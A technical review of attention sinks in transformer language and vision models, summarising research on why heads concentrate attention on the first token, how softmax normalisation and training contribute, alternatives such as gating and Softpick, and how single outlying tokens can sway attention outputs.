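Removing the sink tests the even-spreading idea most directly. It forced the head to spread the spare weight among ordinary tokens, and the error rose almost eightfold. The researchers didn't retrain the model after removing the sink, so it couldn't learn a better way to spread the weight. The experiment shows that the trained model depends on its sink, while the earlier runs show that training produces a sink even when cancellation is available.

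### Heads that switch on and off

Barbero and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example text, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS had the shortest, so the head writes a large update after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

In other heads, attention depends on the kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that attends mainly to the first token in Wikipedia prose but to other tokens in computer code. Setting the head's value vectors to zero made the model's predictions significantly worse on code but hardly changed them on prose. Guo and colleagues call such a head active when it contributes substantially and dormant when it doesn't.

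A head that attends to the sink at most positions may thus still be essential at a few others. This could explain why models have many more heads with strong sinks than heads that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each input, they set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could silence just over 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of heads passed Barbero and colleagues' 0.8 threshold. The two figures come from different prompts and the 12% is an average over models, but the gap is large.

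The length of a head's output was the best guide to whether the head was inactive. Checking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, in part because a head can also do nothing by attending to several tokens with short value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to treat very even (high-entropy) attention as a sign of inactivity because it tends to occur in early layers, which are important to the model. Consistent with this, disabling high-entropy heads damaged Qwen3-0.6B.

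Guo and colleagues also studied how training produces both the high attention and the short value vector. They trained a small transformer on strings of characters. Most characters followed fixed transition probabilities, but after any of three trigger characters, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. After a non-trigger character, the feed-forward block already predicted well, so anything the head added could only make the prediction worse. According to the researchers, a feedback loop then creates the sink:

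1. Training moves the unneeded attention towards the token whose value does the least harm.
2. Many positions now add this token's value to their own vectors, so training shrinks the value further.
3. The shorter value makes the token an even better place for unneeded attention.

In a simplified mathematical version, if the first token's value stays small and constant, its logit grows roughly as ½ log t, where t is the training time. Checkpoints of OLMo-7B show a similar sequence, though this evidence comes from a single test sentence. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the full stop quickly rose to between 90% and 100% of the total, and their value vectors became much shorter between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

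Mathematically, instead of being a strong sink, the first token could have a moderate logit and a value that exactly cancels the contributions of all the other tokens. But this works only if every text contains the same number of each character, which the analysis assumes for simplicity. Real texts vary, so a fixed value at the first token could not cancel the rest every time. This may be why training produces a strong sink in practice.

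### Do sinks keep tokens from mixing too much?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the network as a whole by limiting how much information tokens exchange. Too much mixing can lead to rank collapse. In a related problem, when a long text ends with a repeated token, the vectors of the last two tokens can become almost identical. A head that attends to a sink with a near-zero value mixes in very little information from other tokens, so the vectors stay distinct.

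To measure mixing, the researchers ask how much the final vector of token j changes when the initial vector of token i changes slightly. They prove an upper limit:

‖∂xⱼ(final) / ∂xᵢ(initial)‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ_paths (ᾱ₁ · ᾱ₂ · … · ᾱ_L)

L is the number of layers, and C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A path is a chain of tokens along which the change can travel from i to j, with one step per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads. If the change stays at the same token during a step, ᾱ includes an extra term for the residual connection.

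Attention to a sink reduces the weight of these paths. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in every head and the other weights keep their proportions, each step between two ordinary tokens has a fifth of its former weight. A path with two such steps has one twenty-fifth. Extra layers, heads and tokens create more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

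Their results fit both predictions. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although all the models predicted text about equally well. Sink rates also rise with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, as predicted. But that result doesn't distinguish the mixing account from the simpler no-op account, since a larger model may also have more specialised heads, which would be idle more often.

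To test the effect on mixing directly, the researchers changed one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change spread much more when they removed BOS, and the attention maps became smoother. They also gave the model addition problems of increasing length. The final token vectors stayed further apart with BOS than without it, and the gap widened as the problems got longer.

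Besides increasing mixing, however, removing BOS may impair the model generally. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always first, removing it severely degraded prediction, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS similarly, some of the extra spread may come from this general impairment. A fairer test would compare two models that both work well, one with sinks and one without.

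If the mixing account is right, sinks give the model some general protection against outlying tokens, because a corrupted word has less influence on the rest of the text. But like dilution, sinks also reduce the influence of useful words. The upper limit also assumes fixed attention weights, so it doesn't cover a corrupted token that draws attention away from the sink.

### Some sinks broadcast a signal

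Some heavily attended tokens have value vectors of ordinary length. When many tokens attend to one of these, they all receive nearly the same update, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. Broadcasts and no-ops both appear as a bright vertical stripe on an attention map, so the map alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on a task that requires broadcasting. The model had to pick one of 32 random token vectors, rotate it and add the result to every token. Both layers learned to give the chosen token more than 90% of their attention on average. In the first layer, the chosen token's value vectors were about as long as those of other tokens.

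Replacing the chosen token's value with one from a different example, while leaving the attention weights unchanged, tested which layer carried the message. In the second layer, the replacement made the model broadcast the other example's message, and the error relative to that message fell from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, it had little effect, even though setting the value to zero there was very harmful. Strong attention and a long value vector therefore don't prove that a token carries the message.

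Fesser and colleagues tell the types of sink apart by measuring the length of the sink's value vector, relative to those of other tokens, and the stable rank of the head's outputs. Stable rank estimates how many independent directions the outputs occupy, and it is 1 if every token receives a multiple of the same vector. A very short value vector indicates a no-op. A value vector of ordinary length indicates a broadcast if the stable rank is also near 1.

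They applied these measurements to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had values of normal length and a stable rank near 1.

Interventions confirmed that the groups work differently. For the no-op sinks, zeroing the value or replacing it with a sink value from another image barely changed the final patch vectors. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. For the broadcast sinks, zeroing the value had a large effect. But using another image's sink value changed the vectors much less than using an ordinary token's value, so the signal was largely the same for every image. It seems closer to a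 constant offset than a summary of the image.

The vision results may not carry over to language models. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can gather information from the whole image and pass it on. In a decoder-only language model, BOS can attend only to itself, so it can broadcast a constant but no information about the text. A sink at a full stop could broadcast such information, because it can attend to everything before it. The only pretrained models on which Fesser and colleagues ran their causal tests were vision models, so the share of broadcast sinks in language models is still unknown.

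### Why the first token becomes the sink

The usual explanation starts from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As Xiao and colleagues point out, this means every later token can attend to the first one. No other token can serve as a sink for the whole text. BERT's separator token had a similar advantage because it was present in every input and was never masked out in training.

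Barbero and colleagues tested whether BOS is necessary for sinks to form. They trained small models on texts of 2,048 tokens, some with BOS and some without. A model trained without BOS had a sink rate of 65% at the first token, whatever that token was. A model trained with BOS always in first place had a rate of 91%, but this fell to 0.05% when they removed BOS at test time. Sinks thus form without BOS, but a model always trained with BOS in first place learns to depend on it for its sinks.

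The first position is also special because it often contains BOS, has its own position encoding, and can attend only to itself under the causal mask. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) separated these properties in existing models, using 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each.

When BOS was swapped with the 16th token, Llama-2-7B had a sink rate of 92% at the first position and 76% at BOS in its new place. In Mistral-7B, the corresponding rates were 17% and 64%. Both BOS and the first position can therefore attract attention, and which matters more depends on the model.

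For the other tests, they left BOS out. To test position encoding, they altered the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so this only required a different rotation. Separately, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token always does. The table gives the sink rates:

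| Model | First token | First token with altered position | 16th token | 16th token attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Changing the encoded position made little difference in most models, but forcing an ordinary token to attend to itself turned it into a sink in four of the five. Mistral-7B responded weakly. Its sink rate at the first position is 98% with BOS and 3% without, a pattern similar to that of the small models that always had BOS in training.

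Kiya and colleagues think the cause is a lack of mixing. Most tokens receive an average of several value vectors, but a token that attends only to itself receives its own value vector unchanged. An average of unrelated vectors is shorter than a typical vector among them, so an unmixed output may stand out enough for later layers to detect it. A model could then find the start of a text without using the position encoding.

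They tested this idea with texts that repeat a single token. All the value vectors are then identical, so averaging leaves them unchanged even when attention covers many positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they inserted a different token near the start, the sinks and massive activations appeared only before it. Three of the five models consistently produced sinks and massive activations in these insertion tests, while Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B did so only for some choices of tokens. Unmixed values are therefore one cause of first-position sinks, but probably not the only one.

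### What changes just before a sink forms

A sink usually becomes visible at a certain layer. Yang and Song looked for signs of it at earlier layers in the hidden states, the token vectors in the residual stream. They defined the start of a sink as the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, counting only attention from the 17th token onward.

For each prompt and layer, they treated the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, subtracted the average row from each and computed the singular values. Each singular value measures how much the tokens differ along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the tokens differ mostly along those few directions.

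Yang and Song then tested whether the singular values help predict when a sink will form. Sinks tend to form at a typical depth, so Yang and Song compared prompts only at the same layer of the same model. Adding the singular values to the attention data raised the average precision for predicting a sink in the next layer from 0.857 to 0.913, where 1 is perfect. In the strictest comparison, the singular values helped predict sinks only up to two or three layers away.

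The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a follow-up test of Qwen3 on 372 new prompts, the gain in predicting a sink exactly two layers ahead was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.22. The main tests also used prompts of only 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, the sink formed at the same layer in 499 of 500 Qwen3 prompts, which left almost no variation to predict.

To test for a causal effect, Yang and Song changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, so any effect had to appear in later layers. Compared with random changes of the same size, these edits altered later sinks in Qwen2.5, GLM-Z1 and GPT-OSS. The effects were mostly small, and changes that resembled an approaching sink weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The overall arrangement of the token vectors thus influences sinks, but no single measure of it can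 be adjusted to control sink strength consistently across models.

The results also complicate the link between sinks and massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's residual-stream vector surge at the same depth, and concluded that the long vector triggers the sink. In Qwen3, Yang and Song found that the sink formed at layer 3 in 10 prompts and at layer 7 in 40. The jump to extreme activations came at layer 6 in both groups, so in the first group the sink formed before the activations that might have explained it.

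## Does softmax normalisation cause attention sinks?

Softmax normalisation helps cause attention sinks, but it doesn't produce them on its own. On one simple task, a single softmax head can succeed only by using a sink, and language models whose attention weights don't have to add up to one rarely form sinks. But softmax models also form few sinks when training gives their heads little need to output nothing, and giving heads another way to do so doesn't always remove the sink.

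### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, analyses a task based on heads that switch on and off, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Each text begins with BOS, and one later token, at a random position j, is a trigger. At the trigger, the head has to output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS:

yⱼ = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

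Here xₖ is the vector of the k-th token. The head must output zero at all other positions. Three coordinates of each vector mark the token as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, which has none.

The main theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head, and it measures the head's error as the largest error at any position in any possible text. For any small ε and δ, if this error is low enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the head gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position other than the trigger.

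The proof starts from a head with very low error and no sink, and derives a contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so its value vector must be almost zero.
2. Suppose that an ordinary token x comes second. Its output combines the values of BOS and x, and must also be almost zero. BOS adds almost nothing, so the weight on x multiplied by the value of x must be almost zero. Extra tokens can only lower this weight, so the product stays small in longer texts. A similar argument with three tokens covers attention to earlier ordinary tokens.
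3. Without a sink, some ordinary tokens get a noticeable weight. Their weight times their value is almost zero, so the value itself must be almost zero.
4. The content is random, so two of these tokens, z and z′, differ clearly in one coordinate and agree in all the others. Place each of them between BOS and the same trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ clearly.
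5. The values of BOS, z and z′ are all almost zero, so the head's two outputs are both close to multiples of the value of t. They can differ noticeably only along that one direction. The proof picks a coordinate for z and z′ that points mostly elsewhere, so at least one output must be wrong.

The head needs informative value vectors to output the average at the trigger. These vectors would add unwanted content to the output at every other position unless almost all the attention went to BOS.

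Uniform attention fails as early as the second position, where the head would output half the value of x and there is no other token to cancel it. Longer texts can have the same problem, because their tokens might be nearly identical, and averaging nearly identical vectors barely shrinks them. Ordinary tokens also share a marker coordinate, which averaging doesn't shrink.

The theorem depends on its strict definition of error. If we counted only the average error, used long texts and left out the shared marker, zero-mean content would largely cancel, and uniform attention would output roughly zero. The theorem therefore rules out uniform attention as a reliable way to abstain, but not as an approximate one. It also doesn't specify how low the error must be before a sink becomes unavoidable. Finally, it requires that the head produce a nonzero output at the trigger, since a head that always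 outputs zero could do so with all-zero values and any attention pattern.

The restriction to one head matters too, because two heads can solve the task by subtraction. One head uses the value matrix V and the other uses −V, where V maps BOS to zero. At ordinary positions, both heads attend uniformly and their outputs cancel exactly. At the trigger, the first head averages the tokens after BOS, while the second attends to BOS and adds nothing. The two heads can reach any desired accuracy if their logits at the trigger are large enough, and they use BOS as a sink only at the trigger.

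Training doesn't seem to produce this solution. When Ran-Milo trained a two-layer model with two heads per layer, every head formed a strong sink. Strict necessity can't explain that, so something about training must also favour sinks.

For networks with several layers, Ran-Milo proves the weaker result that at least one layer must give BOS almost all the attention at some ordinary position. If no layer did, the second token would keep at least a share ε of its attention on itself in each of D layers, so at least εᴰ of its own value would reach the output. The proof therefore works only if the network's error is small compared with εᴰ. For ε = 0.1 and 32 layers, εᴰ is 10⁻³², far below the error of any real network. The theorem also covers only stacks of single-head attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per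 layer, one head gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads formed clear sinks.

### The same task without normalisation

Ran-Milo also shows that the task itself doesn't require a sink. ReLU attention replaces the exponential with a function that turns negative scores into zero, and it doesn't force the weights to add up to one. The weight from position i to position k is

αᵢₖ = max(0, sᵢₖ) / (i − 1)

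The division by i − 1 depends only on the position, so all the weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo chooses queries and keys so that the score is 1 when position i holds the trigger and position k holds anything but BOS, and 0 otherwise. At ordinary positions, every weight is zero. When the trigger is at position j, each token after BOS gets weight 1/(j − 1) there, which gives exactly the right average. BOS gets zero weight at every position. The ReLU models that Ran-Milo trained also formed no sinks, consistent with Guo and colleagues' results in their own small transformers.

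The proof extends to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises the weights on the others, so it doesn't depend on the exponential in softmax.

### When training produces sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested the role of normalisation by training a series of Llama-style models on ordinary text, changing one part of the setup at a time. Each model had about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The standard version had a sink rate of 18% at the first token.

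All the standard models used softmax, but they didn't all form sinks. Sinks first appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. Low learning rates delayed and weakened them, and training for the same number of steps on a much smaller dataset eliminated them. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the sink rate from 15% without any penalty to 41% at a strength of 0.5, with slightly worse predictions. A much stronger penalty ruined the model and removed its sinks.

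The training data also influenced where the sink formed. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink rate was 14% at the second token and 2% at the first. When they always put the same token in second or third place, that token became the sink.

The most informative experiment gave each head an extra learned key k* with a value fixed at zero. The head's output became

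o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (exp(q · k*/√d) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the sink rate at the first token fell to zero. The model predicted text as well as before. Adding a learned value vector to the output without adding a key changed almost nothing. So the heads needed somewhere to put attention, which the first token normally provides.

The researchers then fixed the value of the extra key at increasing lengths, with all its coordinates equal:

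| Length of the extra value | Sink rate at the extra key | Sink rate at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 28.0% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

As the extra key became more harmful, the heads stopped attending to it, and some attended again to the first token, whose value they could still shrink. This is strong evidence for the no-op account, because a head that only needed a constant term in its scores would have been less sensitive to the extra key's value.

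Finally, the researchers changed how the model computes attention weights. Sigmoid attention gives each token the weight 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which doesn't depend on any other token. The researchers tested it with and without dividing the weights by their sum. They also tested weights that can be negative, computed from learned features of the query and key:

| Attention weights | Normalisation in training | Sink rate | Validation loss |
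|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Divide by the sum | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Divide by the sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | None | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Possibly negative | Divide by the absolute sum, or by 1 if that is larger | 0.2% | 3.85 |

To measure sinks in the models without normalisation, the researchers divided the weights by their sum after training, so the low figure doesn't simply reflect smaller weights. Comparing the two sigmoid models is the cleanest test of normalisation, because both use the same function. The last row suggests that the sign of the weights matters too, since negative weights let a head cancel one token's contribution with another's.

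The result held in models with one billion parameters. Replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention cut the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* kept softmax and changed the training objective instead. Its small models, with about one million parameters, had to look up the value for a given key in a text full of filler. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when training rewarded correct predictions at every position, but 4.9% when only the final answer counted. A head trained only on the final answer rarely has to produce a useful output in the middle of filler, so it has less need for a no-op.

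Both versions answered about a third of the questions correctly, so the researchers conclude that the sink wasn't helping with retrieval. This is weak evidence, because neither version had learned the task well. A model can get a quarter of the answers right by naming any value that appears in the text.

### Does training favour concentrated attention anyway?

Ran-Milo's two-head models formed sinks even though they could have used subtraction instead. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) propose that this happens because softmax makes gradient descent drift towards concentrated attention, even when uniform attention would solve the task equally well.

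They simplify a head to a set of value vectors vᵢ and logits aᵢ, and training can adjust all of them freely. The output is the usual weighted sum, Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ, where s is now the softmax of a. The goal is to make the output extend as far as possible in a fixed direction β, as in two-way classification. Uniform weights would be enough, because training could turn every value vector towards β.

Let uᵢ be the dot product of vᵢ and β, which measures how useful token i's value is. For very small training steps, the changes are

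duᵢ/dt = r‖β‖² sᵢ

daᵢ/dt = r sᵢ (uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σⱼ sⱼuⱼ

The positive factor r shrinks as the loss falls. A token's logit rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average ū and falls if it is less useful (second equation). A token's value also improves faster when the token gets more attention (first equation), so a small initial advantage grows. Varre and colleagues prove that if all the logits start out equal and the uᵢ differ, the attention eventually goes entirely to the token that started with the highest uᵢ.

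Attention can take a very long time to concentrate. The upper limit on a rival's weight, relative to the winner's, falls only about as fast as 1/log t. If the head has to match a fixed vector and training minimises the squared error, the loss vanishes before attention has fully concentrated, so it becomes only partly concentrated. The softmax denominator produces the comparison with ū. Sigmoid and ReLU attention have no such term, and they didn't show the same drift in simulations.

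The theory explains concentration better than it explains no-ops. In the theory's model, the favoured token's value grows, whereas the typical sink in a language model has a value close to zero. The favoured token looks more like one of the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers. A silent sink requires something like the feedback loop that Guo and colleagues described, in which attention moves to the least harmful token and training then shrinks that token's value. Real logits and values also come from matrices that all tokens share, so training can't adjust them one by one.

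Larger experiments fit the general prediction. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete word pairs that had appeared earlier in a text. Models with positive, normalised attention weights generally had more heads that put over 90% of their attention on the first token. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one with softmax and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their attention on the token with the highest logit. This measure includes concentration on useful tokens, so it doesn't measure sinks directly.

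### Five ways to let a head output nothing

If heads use sinks because they can't attend to nothing, a model with a direct way to output zero should need them less. Researchers have tried several. In this table, pⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight of token j and o is the head's output:

| Method | Formula | When the output is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped softmax | αⱼ = clip((ζ − γ)pⱼ + γ, 0, 1) | Every pⱼ is below a threshold |
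| Softmax with an added 1 | αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ)) | All logits are far below zero |
| Learned sink logit | αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ)) | All logits are far below b |
| Softpick | αⱼ = max(0, exp(sⱼ) − 1) / Σₘ \|exp(sₘ) − 1\| | No logit is above zero |
| Output gating | o′ = sigmoid(g(x)) · o | The gate is almost closed |

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed both clipped softmax and an early form of gating. They argued that a softmax head can reach an exact no-op only if the gap between logits is infinite, so training keeps widening the gap. For example, if a sink competes with 1,000 tokens that have equal logits, its logit must be about 11.5 higher than theirs to limit their combined attention to 1%. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3 to the gap.

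Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1. In BERT, it worked well with ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, which turns every weight below about 0.029 into zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 35 or more tokens therefore outputs exactly zero, so uniform attention becomes a way to abstain. But the threshold stays the same as the text grows, so it would also zero the output of heads that do useful work by averaging over many words.

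Their gate multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a tiny network computes from the token's own vector. In BERT-base, the simplest version increases the parameter count by less than 0.009%.

In the 2023 essay *Attention Is Off By One*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. Kaul and colleagues found that this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with exp(b), where b is a learned logit for each head.

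*MiniMax Sparse Attention* tested this learned sink logit in a model with about 10 billion parameters. The logit absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads but received little in several others, where the first token remained the sink. Adding the logit did not consistently improve perplexity on agent tasks, so MiniMax left it out of the final design.

This seems to conflict with the 60-million-parameter experiment, in which an extra key with a zero value completely took over as the sink. Apart from model size, one difference is that an extra key's score depends on the query, whereas b is the same for every query. Like the added 1, a constant b becomes less effective in long texts unless the head lowers all its other logits. Continuing to use the first token may be easier to learn, because its score can change with the query. MiniMax didn't test this explanation.

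In MiniMax's sparse models, a small selection network picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query, and the model attends only to those blocks. The network could therefore also avoid a sink by leaving out the first block, but it learned to pick that block with high probability in every layer and head, even when nothing forced it to. Because the network is trained to match the main attention weights, its choice probably reflects how much attention the main heads give the first token.

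Softpick, introduced by Zuhri and colleagues in 2025, gives exactly zero weight to any token with a logit of zero or less, so a head can ignore every token at once. In small models, it removed attention sinks with a training loss close to that of softmax. However, *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) reports that Zuhri and colleagues saw the advantage shrink in larger models.

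One possible cause is the denominator. In softmax, a very negative logit adds almost nothing to it, but in Softpick it adds nearly 1. Suppose one relevant token has a logit of 2 and 100 irrelevant tokens each have a logit of −10. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.999, while Softpick gives it 0.06. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the Softpick weight drops to 0.006. To prevent this, a head would have to keep the logits of all irrelevant tokens just below zero.

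Sood and colleagues found that a model without the negative terms in its denominator doesn't train. With random initial parameters, every layer had some positions where no logit was positive, so the denominator was zero. At nearby positions it was almost zero, and gradients exceeded 10¹². Although the negative terms dilute attention in long texts, they also keep the denominator away from zero at the start of training.

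Sood and colleagues then kept Softpick's formula and ignored the negative terms only when computing the denominator's gradient. They tested whether models with 230 million parameters could retrieve a number hidden in filler text. The modified version succeeded in 100% of texts of about 1,000 tokens and 78% of texts of about 2,000. Ordinary Softpick failed every time, although a Softpick model with 130 million parameters had succeeded in 99.8% of the shorter texts.

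Both versions compute attention the same way after training, so dilution alone can't explain why only one of them failed. The gradients during training must also have mattered, unless the difference was chance, which is possible because the researchers trained only one model of each type and size. Softpick heads can also die. If every logit at a position is negative, the weights and their gradients are all zero, so the head gets no signal there that could revive it. The 230-million-parameter Softpick model ended with 29 dead heads out of 238, and the modified version with 23.

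*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added an input-dependent gate to the output of each attention head. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. When all heads shared one gate score, the share fell only to 30.1%. This makes sense if gates replace sinks as a way for heads to do nothing, because one head may be idle at a position where another is active.

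The result also helps to separate the two explanations for sinks. A gated head still uses softmax, so the training bias that Varre and colleagues describe should still push its attention towards a few tokens. Yet the first-token sink almost vanished, which suggests that it arises mainly from the need for a no-op, although heads may still concentrate their attention on other tokens.

The small models in the 2026 comparison didn't reproduce the effect. The first token received 26.1% of attention with a gate and 31.6% without one, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. The average gate value was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu, Wang and colleagues' model. The small models had trained for only 1,500 steps and had not yet learned to close their gates, so they provide little evidence about whether gating works.

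The experiments also aren't enough to answer the question in the paper's title. The paper was inspired by Kimi K3, which combines gating with linear attention and accepts a million tokens, but the experiments used texts of 96 to 768 tokens. As texts lengthened over that range, the first token's share of attention in the ungated model fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but rose from about 30 to 97 times what an even split would give it. The models that mixed linear and softmax attention had smaller sinks but performed worse than chance on the lookup task, so we can conclude little from the comparison.

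### Does Mamba have sinks without softmax?

If normalisation were the only cause, a network without it should have no sinks. Mamba is a useful test case because it has no softmax. It reads text one token at a time and stores information in a fixed-size memory. Ran-Milo remarks that sinks don't appear in Mamba-based models, citing *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy and colleagues, 2025). But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increases with depth and dominates in the later layers.

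The two claims rest on different ideas of a sink. We can write the output of Mamba's central layer at position l as a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens, as in attention. For each coordinate of the vector, the coefficient of an earlier token j is

Aₗⱼ = (xₗᵀ S xⱼ) · Δ(xⱼ) · exp(−a · [Δ(xⱼ₊₁) + … + Δ(xₗ)])

S is a learned matrix, a is a positive decay rate, and Δ is a positive step size that the layer computes from each token. The coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to any particular number. They can all be zero, for example if Sᵀxₗ is zero. The constraint behind Ran-Milo's theorem therefore doesn't apply to Mamba, and a layer can output nothing without using a sink.

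Within one layer, the coefficients also tend to shrink with distance. If aΔ is 0.1 for every token, the exponential factor for a token 100 positions back is about 0.00005. The attraction Nguyen and colleagues describe builds up over many layers instead. They prove that, in a simplified model with the same parameters in every layer, the direction of almost every token vector converges exponentially with depth to the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The proof also assumes that all coordinates share the same step size and decay rate, that S is symmetric, and that x₁ᵀSx₁ is positive.

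The cause is the order in which tokens can influence each other. Later tokens can't influence the first token, so its direction never changes in this model. Only the first token pulls on the second, and each later token is pulled by tokens that are already moving towards the first. This mechanism doesn't require softmax, and Nguyen and colleagues extend the analysis to causal attention and to classical time-series models.

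The attraction in the Mamba theorem makes all the token vectors alike, whereas a no-op sink, on Barbero and colleagues' account, helps to keep them distinct. The Falcon-Mamba result is also hard to compare with ordinary sink rates. Mamba has a separate coefficient, positive or negative, for each coordinate, so an "attention" score for a whole token depends on how one combines them.

Ran-Milo's remark and the Falcon-Mamba result can therefore both be right. The first token may dominate in a deep Mamba model because of its position in the causal order, without serving as a place for unneeded attention. Replacing its contribution with an ordinary token's, as Fesser and colleagues did with sinks in vision transformers, would help show whether it serves that purpose.

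## Does attention suppress an outlying token, or can the token take over?

Attention can do either. An outlying token has little influence on a head's output if its attention weight is small, and a head can learn in training to give certain kinds of outlier a small weight. But the output is a weighted average, so one extreme value can shift it, and a token whose key matches the query well enough can take almost all the weight. In experiments, small transformers trained on data with corrupted examples learn to ignore the corrupted examples even when they outnumber the clean ones, but irrelevant text can make pretrained language models less accurate.

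### How much one token can change the output

Suppose that we remove token j and softmax rescales the remaining weights. Before the removal, the output o was a mixture of token j's value and o₋ⱼ, the output without token j:

o = αⱼvⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)o₋ⱼ

Solving for o₋ⱼ and subtracting it from o gives the token's influence:

o − o₋ⱼ = αⱼ(vⱼ − o) / (1 − αⱼ)

A token's influence on the attention output depends on its weight and on how far its value lies from that output. A token with a small weight has little influence unless its value is far from the others.

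The first equation also implies that o − o₋ⱼ = αⱼ(vⱼ − o₋ⱼ). If no value vector is longer than V_max, the average o₋ⱼ can't be either, so the influence is at most 2αⱼV_max. For example, a token with 1% of the attention can change the output by at most 2% of V_max.

A head can suppress outlying tokens by learning queries and keys that give them low scores, and its output always stays within the range of the values. But this applies only within one head in one layer. An outlying token can also influence its neighbours in earlier layers, and they can carry its effect forward even if the head gives the token itself almost no weight.

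### Why an average is a weak defence

When a head attends equally to 100 tokens, its output is the mean of their values. If 99 of the values are 0 and one is 1,000, the output is 10, while the median would be 0. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is about one half for the median but 1/n for the mean of n values, since one bad value is enough to move the mean.

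An outlier distorts the output more if its logit is also high. If its logit is 10 higher than those of 999 other tokens, which all have equal logits, it gets a weight of 0.96, and the output is almost entirely the outlier's value. A token's influence grows in proportion to its value but, while its weight is small, exponentially with its logit, so an unusual key can distort the output more than an unusual value.

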